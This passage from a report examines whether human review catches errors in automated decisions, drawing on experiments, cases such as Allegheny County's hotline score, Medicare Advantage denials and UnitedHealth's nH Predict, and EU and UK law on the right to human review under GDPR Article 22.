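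These differences are small, and the reviewers had little chance to do better because they saw only the same nine facts as the model, such as a pupil's favourite subject and family background. Nothing on the screen showed them when a pupil had done much better than those facts would suggest. The researchers paid a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy, but this could not make up for the missing information. Ruth's caseworker would have the same problem if she had to check a fraud score using only the changes of address that had produced it.

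### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People can anchor on a number they see on a screen, adjusting too little from it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better if they commit to a judgment before seeing an AI system's assessment. They asked 150 Spanish volunteers to judge the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way and an assessment from a fictitious AI system, which contradicted the witnesses in the last case. Half the volunteers gave their judgment before seeing the assessment and half gave it afterwards.

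In the last case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the system's wrong assessment were correct, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But when the people who judged first then had to confirm or change the system's assessment, only 43% of them answered correctly. In the other group, 34% did, and the difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the software's wrong assessment, but 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, even though all the witnesses supported the same conclusion. An agency that measured only how often its staff agreed with the software would not notice influence that fell short of full agreement.

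A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced a similar pattern. When the witnesses cleared a defendant and the system wrongly suggested guilt, people who judged the case before seeing the system's assessment rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for people who had already seen it. Once everyone had seen the assessment, only about 30% of each group corrected all three of the system's errors.

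Other experiments are more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less, though they did not ignore it completely. In one of Green and Chen's 2019 experiments, people who made predictions both before and after seeing the risk score were the most accurate.

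Judging a case before seeing the system's assessment may also make people ignore good advice. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the system assessed the other two cases correctly. Only 35% of people who judged first got both right, compared with 63% of those who saw the system's assessments first. This difference disappeared in the larger experiment. On balance, judging first probably helps, but an agency should also record the first judgment so that somebody can see when the software has changed a reviewer's mind. Agudo and colleagues go further and suggest that a person should decide, the software should provide a second opinion, and another person should settle disagreements, but they did not test this arrangement.

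### Advice that suits a prejudice

People may check an algorithm's answer less carefully when it matches what they already believe. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in three studies. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to accept the prediction from an algorithm than from a human expert. In the second study, with 904 people, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

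Their third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination. The result is reassuring about those officials at that time, but they were judging an imaginary teacher, which is very different from working through a queue of real benefit claims.

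*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers against the clock and to decide how much of a loan to repay. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of the earlier participants. Some had no advice, some had advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "fair" model that ignored both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

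The professionals followed the generic and fair models equally often. The researchers had warned those using the generic model that it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how it marked each applicant for gender and nationality. Human oversight still did not prevent the discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people could still override it to suit their own preferences. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

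Incentives may explain part of this. The researchers paid each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed, and paid nothing for fairness. In their tests, the discriminatory hiring model was also more accurate, at 91% against 85%. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A loan officer with a profit target faces much the same choice, so this result may apply to real offices better than most experimental results do.

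### Checking faces

A person who checks a face recognition match has some independent evidence because she can look at the two photographs herself. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave each of 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of passport-style photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial face recognition program could mistake for each other, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers did not see the program's answer.

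Such a program gives each pair a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that only a lenient threshold would let through, and 21% of those that would also pass a much stricter one. A strict threshold removes the pairs that a person could most easily tell apart, so the remaining false matches are between people who look very much alike.

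A strict threshold still protects more people overall, even though reviewers miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a program compares ten million pairs of different people. If its threshold lets through one pair in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers like these volunteers would accept roughly 900 of them. If it lets through one in 100,000, it produces 100 false matches, and the reviewers would accept about 20.

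The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones. Keeping 67% of genuine matches and 21% of false ones roughly triples the odds that a remaining match is correct. The worked example assumed that the caseworker's review multiplied the odds of guilt by 2.25, which is not wildly optimistic by comparison, at least for a task this simple.

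Real reviewers would probably do worse than the volunteers, who saw sharp photographs and had no time limit. The volunteers also did not know that software had matched the faces, whereas a border officer or detective would. Most of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more inclined to answer "different". A border officer may see thousands of correct matches between two false ones, and the experiment does not show whether she would still be looking carefully when the next false one came.

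The volunteers also accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some programs as from others, although the programs were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues therefore recommend that, before buying a program, organisations consider how easily people can catch its errors.

### Checking debt claims in court

If someone sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can order payment based only on the creditor's papers. This is called a default judgment. As with an automated debt notice, nobody hears from the person who has to pay. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond. Lawyers employed by the court check up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each, although the average file is about 55 pages long.

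Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim made too late, and another 10% had defects that should have reduced the award. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in one random sample from these cases, though six had serious defects.

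The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, a language model. For each legal requirement, it recommended whether the file should pass, quoted the relevant passages and linked to their pages. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. Half the students had the assistant.

| Who checked the requirements | Average accuracy |
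|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| Assistant alone | 93% |
| Students with the assistant | 94% |

The assistant also cut the time per requirement by about a quarter, so a student checking all seven requirements would take a little over four minutes with it, compared with nearly six without it. Accuracy improved most when students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment, which is much faster to confirm when quoted than to find.

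The assistant therefore helped the students a great deal, but they added only about one percentage point to what it could do alone, and that gain could be due to chance. They scored slightly lower than the assistant on the requirement that the sum requested match the original claim. They caught most of its mistakes but also accepted some that unaided students had avoided. For an agency that wants a person to correct its software, the small gain over the assistant alone is more relevant than the larger gain over people working alone.

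Rare defects were particularly hard to identify correctly. Only six of the 204 reviews in each group concerned a file without adequate proof of who now owned the debt. When students rejected a file on this ground, they were right 12% of the time without the assistant and 21% of the time with it.

The students who worked alone caught eight of 11 defects that should have stopped a case, whereas the court had missed all six in its sample. The students had more than twice as long as the court's lawyers and a checklist of the requirements, and either could explain the difference. They also knew they were being studied. Worledge and colleagues point out, though, that court staff have experience the students lacked. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether staff come to trust the assistant too much once they are used to it.

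### Experts doing their own jobs

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on real applications to a selective American university during its 2022 admissions round. The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission with about equal accuracy. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. For each of 19,545 applications, the model that supplied the score was chosen at random.

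The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Among these, applicants whose files showed the higher score were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The officers evidently did not copy the score. They also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university had told them to treat the score as a rough guide to where to focus.

This does not show that the officers catch errors, because an admissions decision has no correct answer to compare with theirs. They may have ignored the scores altogether, in which case good advice would not have influenced them either. The experiment also cannot rule out an effect of about one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants in question were admitted, so such an effect would raise an applicant's chance by roughly a quarter.

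In the first randomised trial of a bail risk tool, the tool's recommendations made no significant difference to error rates. Lee and colleagues report that the recommendations also had little overall effect on what defendants did afterwards. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out that the trial had no group of cases in which the tool decided alone. Researchers could therefore observe directly how the tool affected judges' decisions, but had to estimate how decisions by judges using the tool compared with decisions by the tool alone.

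Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from a wider review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Experts can still depart from a score for bad reasons. A 2019 study of Kentucky by Alex Albright, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that judges overrode a recommended default to impose harsher bond conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones.

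The most hopeful evidence about professionals comes from observation rather than an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studies staff who use a risk score to screen calls to a child welfare hotline. They were less likely to follow the score when the software displayed a wrong one, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Unlike the students predicting maths results, they had information from the call itself.

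### Tested and untested remedies

Researchers have tested only some of the changes that they and others propose.

| Change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person judges before seeing the machine's answer | Direct | Better first judgments, but mixed effects on final decisions |
| The software quotes the evidence for its answer | With no assistant, rather than with one that gives no quotations | Faster and more accurate review |
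| Developers remove gender and nationality from the model | Direct | Less gender bias, but no less nationality bias |
| A stricter threshold for matches | Direct | Fewer false matches, but people miss a larger share of those left |
| More time per case | Indirect: students in a study and lawyers in a court | More defects found, though the students also had a checklist |
| Pay for accurate answers | None: everyone in the experiment had the same terms | Unknown |
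| Guidelines on overriding, training, monitoring and feedback | None in these experiments | Recommended only |
| A third person to settle disagreements | None in these experiments | Recommended only |

The case for giving reviewers independent information is strong, but it comes mainly from comparing different experiments. None of these studies gave half the reviewers independent information, such as a payslip, and withheld it from the other half. The hotline workers and law students had useful evidence to consult and did fairly well, while the people predicting maths results had none and did badly, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

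A model's explanations can help or mislead the people reviewing its decisions. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more likely to accept a model's mistakes when it explained its reasoning. Explanations that point to evidence a person can check seem to work better.

Older research supports two other conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks may have made people rely too much on software. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people examine a decision more thoroughly when they feel accountable for it, and that making tasks less mentally demanding can also reduce automation bias. Accountability could backfire, though, if an agency blames staff for letting fraudsters go but never for accusing innocent people.

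After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommended training, continuous monitoring, guidelines on when to override the AI, and feedback that shows decision-makers their own possible biases. Participants had asked for better guidance on overriding. The proposals are sensible, but the experiment compared three kinds of advice, so it provides no evidence that any of these measures would work.

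### A caseworker with a quota

Laboratory results could understate what a good caseworker can do. She may have years of experience, and she can telephone a claimant, which none of the participants could do. A participant who guesses a pupil's maths rank also has less reason to be careful than somebody who can take away a family's income.

In other respects, review is easier in the laboratory. The volunteers who compared faces finished in about ten minutes, and the law students worked for a single four-hour session. A caseworker may check files every day for years, and after a month of mostly correct outputs she may stop looking. She may also never learn which of her decisions were wrong, because people who receive an unjust debt notice do not always appeal.

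An accurate prediction is also only part of a decision. In experiments published in 2021, Green and Chen found that risk scores could change how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. A caseworker could estimate the chance of fraud perfectly and still be too quick to stop a payment, because she sees a score for fraud risk but none for the risk that the claimant will go hungry.

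The most important difference between the face recognition experiment and agency work may be the effort it takes to disagree. In the experiment, the answers "same" and "different" each took one tap. In an agency, approving a flag may take one click, while overturning it means telephoning the claimant, writing down reasons and finding a supervisor to sign.

Suppose Ruth's caseworker has to finish 60 flagged files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. She needs five minutes to read and approve a flag and 30 minutes to overturn one. At the precision in the worked example, about 45 of the 60 flags are false. To meet her quota, she could overturn only six of them and would have to approve the other 39, even if she recognised every one as false. She would still get a perfect score on a laboratory test of her judgment. The agency could make it easier for her to disagree by counting an overturned flag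 as six files, but none of these experiments tested such a change.

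## Records of human review and appeal in working systems

An agency usually knows how often its staff overturn the software's flags, but not how often they should have. Suppose caseworkers at two benefits agencies each check 1,000 fraud flags and overturn 20, so both agencies can report an override rate of 2%. At the first agency, only those 20 flags are false, and the caseworkers have found every one. At the second, 400 are false, and the caseworkers find 20 of them and approve the other 380.

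A higher override rate isn't necessarily better, because reviewers who overturn flags at random clear fraudsters as readily as innocent people. The rate is informative only if the agency also knows which outputs were wrong and whether reviewers change those more often than correct ones. It can find this out by having independent staff re-examine a random sample of files, including those its reviewers approved. Michigan learned how much its staff had missed only after a scandal, when it overturned almost half of the staff-handled fraud findings it re-examined. Occasionally, a software fault provides the same information.

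### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the child welfare hotline staff who decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects how likely it is that the authorities will later remove a child from the home, or that somebody will call about the child again. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, the software labels the investigation "mandatory". Staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

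The county later discovered that its database had been sending zeros to the model in place of some stored information, so some families had received the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores, compared them with those the staff had seen, and found that most of the errors were small.

Staff overrode 34% of the mandatory labels by not investigating the family. Among labels that were wrong, they overrode 43%. The 34% includes these wrong labels, so the rate for correct labels must be somewhat lower.

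Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The social workers who visited opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the hotline staff had found families who needed help, and had not simply disagreed with the software.

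Hotline staff were much less successful at catching scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they investigated families with overestimated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They still investigated more than half of the families wrongly labelled "mandatory". Some of those investigations were probably justified, since a family with a correct score of 16 may still need one. But staff may also worry more about leaving a child in danger than about investigating a blameless family. A benefits caseworker whose managers worry mainly about fraud could have a similar bias, and notice fraudsters the software missed more readily than innocent people it flagged.

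The researchers suggest several reasons why the staff did fairly well. They had heard the call, they could look up the records the software had misread, and they had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. Staff hired later might not do as well.

The staff corrected many individual cases but apparently did not realise that the software was faulty. The researchers think the staff might have noticed the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score. But the staff might instead have trusted that summary and stopped checking the original records.

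The score also seems to have helped despite its faults. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the software, but the share of investigations that ended with no case for the family fell from 63% to 56%. Other changes could have contributed, although the researchers found none in policy or in the kinds of calls.

### Reviewers who almost always agree

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis on Cigna's list, and the doctors signed the denials in batches.

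Whatever PxDx's error rate, the human review was nominal, because a doctor cannot open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. The denials may still have been mostly correct. Cigna said that the system dealt with routine, low-cost procedures and that nobody went without care, since it checked claims only after treatment. A patient could still receive an unexpected bill.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the company was still fighting the case in September 2026.

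From 2014, Poland's job centres used a questionnaire and a formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Nobody measured how many profiles were wrong, but a short questionnaire is unlikely to have assessed something as complicated as a person's chances of finding work almost perfectly. Poland dropped the system in 2019, after its constitutional court objected to how the government had introduced it.

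Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused a woman will attack her again. The result affects how much protection she receives. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the computed risk level in about 95% of cases.

A 5% override rate could be reasonable if VioGén is usually right. A better test would be how often officers had raised the risk level for women whose partners later attacked them. Even that would be hard to interpret, because raising a woman's risk level may lead the police to keep her former partner away, preventing the attack that would have shown the officer was right.

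### Judges who overrule the score

American judges depart from risk scores far more often, about 30% of the time in the bail trial described earlier. Seeing the score did not significantly change their error rates, but the researchers estimated that the tool would have made more errors on its own, which suggests that many of the departures were wise.

Judges in Virginia received recommendations from a tool about which offenders could safely avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges' departures from the recommendations were related to a defendant's age, marital status, job and race. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the recommendations implied. In a simulation, always following the recommendations would have sent fewer people to prison and shortened sentences, but slightly increased reoffending. So whether the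 judges' departures made things worse depends partly on how one weighs time in prison against new crimes.

Virginia's recommendations influenced judges less over the years. This is some evidence that people don't inevitably become more dependent on a score as they get used to it, though judges have more independence than most caseworkers.

Another study in the review, by Rambachan, estimates that at least 20% of the judges in a set of bail decisions made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases in which they made such mistakes improved the results. The benefits of letting it decide every case were less clear and depended on the policy's goals. A court could use such findings to check certain kinds of decisions more closely, rather than telling all its judges to defer to the algorithm or ignore it.

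### A flag that costs the claimant money

Local authorities review the claims that the British housing benefit model flags. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that about two-thirds of the claims flagged as high-risk over three years were legitimate. The privacy group Big Brother Watch, in its 2025 article *Computer Says No*, puts the number of people wrongly flagged at more than 200,000. If both figures are right, the model flagged roughly 300,000 claims, and council staff found something to correct in about 100,000.

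In this case, the high rate of disagreement with the software is a sign that staff were actually checking. It also means that for every claim they corrected, two households had to prove their entitlement unnecessarily. Some of the 100,000 had probably made honest mistakes, because the model screens for incorrect awards as well as fraud.

The review itself can also cause people to lose benefits wrongly. Big Brother Watch reports that thousands of people had their benefits suspended or ended because they missed a deadline to respond. A missed deadline is poor evidence that a claim is wrong, as HMRC's Child Benefit scheme also showed. A mother of three in Wandsworth, London, lost her housing benefit in 2021 and built up about £20,000 in rent arrears over three years. The council tried to evict her before admitting its mistake and paying her £19,281.06. Her lawyers believe that the model triggered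 the review, but the article does not confirm this.

### Appeals against American health insurers

Medicare is the public health insurance for older and some disabled Americans. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. These plans require the insurer's approval in advance, called prior authorisation, for many expensive treatments. The published figures on these decisions do not separate those made by software from those made by staff, but they are among the best available evidence on what appeals can reveal.

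KFF, a health research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they appealed.

Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal and upheld about 90,000, a reversal rate of about 80%. That rate may not hold for all denials, because more than 3.6 million went unchallenged. Based on the appeals alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unchallenged denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong.

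The reversal rate would equal the error rate only if people with good cases and bad cases were equally likely to appeal. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal she expects to win. But a patient with a strong case may be too ill to appeal, or may not know that he can.

An independent check of a random sample avoids this problem. For its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services sampled 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts examined the files, and doctors also read the medical records in some cases. The office estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules.

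According to KFF, patients or doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Out of 1,000 denials, then, about 75 were appealed and about 60 were reversed. If 130 of the 1,000 were wrong, and every reversal corrected one of these, another 70 wrong denials remained among the 925 that nobody challenged. That is an error rate of about 8%, compared with a reversal rate of about 80% among appealed denials.

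This calculation is rough because the sample covered one week and only the larger insurers. Some reversals may also have followed new documents, in which case the original denial was reasonable given the information available. If so, appeals corrected fewer than 60 of the 130 wrong denials and left more than 70 uncorrected.

With a 13% error rate, these insurers would have wrongly denied nearly 85,000 requests in 2019 if every week had been like the one sampled, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows*.

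The inspector general found that insurers had often applied their own medical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, or had asked for documents when the file already contained enough evidence. A separate sample of refused payments had an error rate of 18%. Most of those errors came from staff overlooking something during manual review or from systems that were not programmed or updated correctly.

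### Why insurers reverse so many denials

A federal rule issued in 2024 required insurers to publish newer figures by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of appealed denials. The fall from 80.7% may not mean that appeals have become harder to win, because the new figures cover fewer insurers, leave out urgent appeals and weight each company by its number of members. The rule doesn't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so these figures can't be used to calculate the share of all denials that insurers reversed.

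Reversal rates were lower for private plans within Medicaid (47%) and for plans bought on the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, and its public quality rating suffers if the reviewer disagrees. The insurer may therefore reverse doubtful denials itself, which raises its reversal rate even if its first decisions are no worse than those of other insurers.

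Comparing reversal rates can be misleading, as the figures for care after a hospital stay show. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two inspector general reports on three kinds of facility. The last column below is the share of denials that people appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that succeeded.

| Facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of all denials |
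|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Appeals reversed a fairly similar share of all denials for nursing facilities and long-term care hospitals. But a far higher share of appeals succeeded for nursing facilities, which makes insurers' decisions about them seem far worse. The success rate may be lower where more people appeal because more of them have weak cases, although the three kinds of care also differ in other ways.

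A success rate of 95% is still alarming, because it means that reviewers overturned almost every nursing facility denial they reconsidered. Even patients who win can lose time they need for recovery. Across the three kinds of facility, an initial denial delayed care by five to six days on average.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The software compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of about six million earlier patients.

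Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that he needed no more, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota.

The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) contains the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure is based on appeals. The plaintiffs allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals against the company's denials, but they allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

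The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, citing a study of marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. If the figure were right, it would weaken the first claim. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong.

More recent evidence supports part of the allegation. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, issued in June 2026, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of those it handled. Insurers that decided requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

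But the reversal rate for denials that did not come from naviHealth was also very high, at about 92% if patients appealed equally often against all companies. So even a reversal rate of 97% does little to show that nH Predict was the cause. The report's summary doesn't mention the software, and these figures concern admissions, whereas much of the lawsuit concerns decisions to end a stay.

According to the complaint, naviHealth set a target of keeping nursing facility stays within 1% of the length the software predicted, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from its predictions. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average stay, an employee could still give one patient an extra week, but only by shortening other patients' stays. Either way, employees would have had a strong reason to follow the prediction even when they knew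 that a patient still couldn't walk.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict software makes coverage decisions. The main remaining claims in the lawsuit are that the company broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions, and that it acted in bad faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) does not yet decide what role the software played. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the software's development and use, including some on staff incentives and discipline, but not the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase could reflect wrongful denials, or stricter decisions on stays that patients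 did not need.

In August 2026, UnitedHealth and the plaintiffs were still arguing about whether the company could add another defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

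## The right to human review in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs are relying on insurance contracts that promised decisions by clinical staff. People in the European Union don't need such a promise, because Article 22 of the GDPR gives them a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. The Uber fine of August 2026 enforced this right. The idea goes back to a French law of 1978, and a 1995 EU directive spread a version of it to all member states.

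The right to human review is limited in scope and timing. Many of the systems described so far would fall outside Article 22 because an official took part in the decision. Where the article allows automation, people usually get a human review only after the decision has taken effect.

### What Article 22 requires

Article 22 of the GDPR applies if software alone makes a decision that has a legal effect on somebody or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision has a legal effect if it changes a person's rights, for example by ending a benefit or cancelling a contract. The preamble's examples of similarly significant decisions are refusing an online credit application and rejecting a job applicant.

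Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a company can't escape the rule on solely automated decisions by paying somebody to click "approve" on every output. Human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Otherwise, the decision remains solely automated.

Lawyers used to disagree about whether people had to object before the rule applied to them, because it is worded as a right. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so it also protects people who don't know that software decided their case.

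Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's note, lists three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. An automated decision may use sensitive data, such as health records, only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law.

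An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. In a case like Ruth's, a person would look at her file, and she could explain that the café had filed two months' wages together and ask for a different result. A law that permits automation must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them, so people's rights against a government agency depend partly on national legislation.

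The rights in Article 22 do not cover decisions that a person genuinely helped to make. Suppose two lenders refuse the same man a loan. The first lets software decide, so he can demand that a person reconsider the decision. At the second, an employee reads his file for ten minutes and agrees with the software. If she misread his salary, he can ask the lender to correct the figure, but Article 22 doesn't entitle him to have another person review the decision.

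### A loan, a flag and an advert

A bank that refuses a loan on its website within seconds has made a solely automated decision with a significant effect. It needs an exception and will probably argue that automation is necessary for the contract. The 2018 guidelines interpret necessity narrowly, so speed and lower costs may not be enough if the bank could achieve the same aim in a less intrusive way. The guidelines do accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may have to sift them automatically. The bank could ask for consent instead of relying on necessity, but an applicant doesn't consent freely if the only alternative is to go without a loan.

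A fraud flag that goes to an official is harder to classify. If the official asks the claimant for payslips and makes up her own mind, she has made the decision and Article 22 does not apply. It does apply if she approves every flag, or if the agency suspends payments as soon as a flag arrives. HMRC's staff suspended Child Benefit by hand, but they had no information that could have led them to disagree with the travel records. A court could reasonably have found that the suspensions were based solely on the match with those records, although no court has ruled on this.

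Most targeted adverts fall outside Article 22 because their effect is too small. The guidelines give the example of a fashion shop advertising to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. Under the guidelines, an advert is more likely to be covered if it exploits a known weakness, for example by repeatedly offering high-interest loans to someone in financial trouble. The gambling adverts that Gladstone and colleagues warned about, aimed at people with little self-control, might also qualify. Target's coupons for nappies probably would not, even though the inference behind them was far more intimate than an applicant's credit score.

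### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts and sells the scores to lenders and other companies. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known in court as OQ asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also said that its customers, rather than SCHUFA itself, made the decisions.

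On that view, nobody would have owed her an explanation of the score. The lender, which had made the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say that the rules on automated decisions did not apply to it. The Court of Justice rejected that view in December 2023. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

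This test depends on how much people rely on a score, regardless of its accuracy. A low override rate is direct evidence of reliance. Clerks in Polish job centres almost never changed a profile, so the profiles would probably have counted as decisions even if all of them had been accurate.

The court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. If one bank refuses 98% of applicants with a low score, and another checks their bank statements and refuses 60%, the same score could be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank but only information when it sends it to the second. SCHUFA may not know how each customer uses its scores, and a customer that wants to avoid trouble has a reason to exaggerate how much independent judgment its staff use.

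### The Dutch guidance on meaningful intervention

After the SCHUFA judgment, regulators still had to work out what a reviewer must do for her involvement to count. The Dutch data protection authority published guidance on this in July 2025, after consulting companies and experts. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice, intervention under the guidance must have a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic. The guidance gives organisations questions and examples on five factors: people, technology, design, process and governance.

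A failure under any one of these headings can make review worthless. Staff in Allegheny County had the experience to judge a family's case, but their screen did not show the data behind a wrong score, which is a design fault. If a caseworker must finish 60 files a day, the fault is in the process, however well trained she is. If managers punish staff for departing from a prediction, as the plaintiffs say naviHealth did, the fault is in governance, and a better screen would not help.

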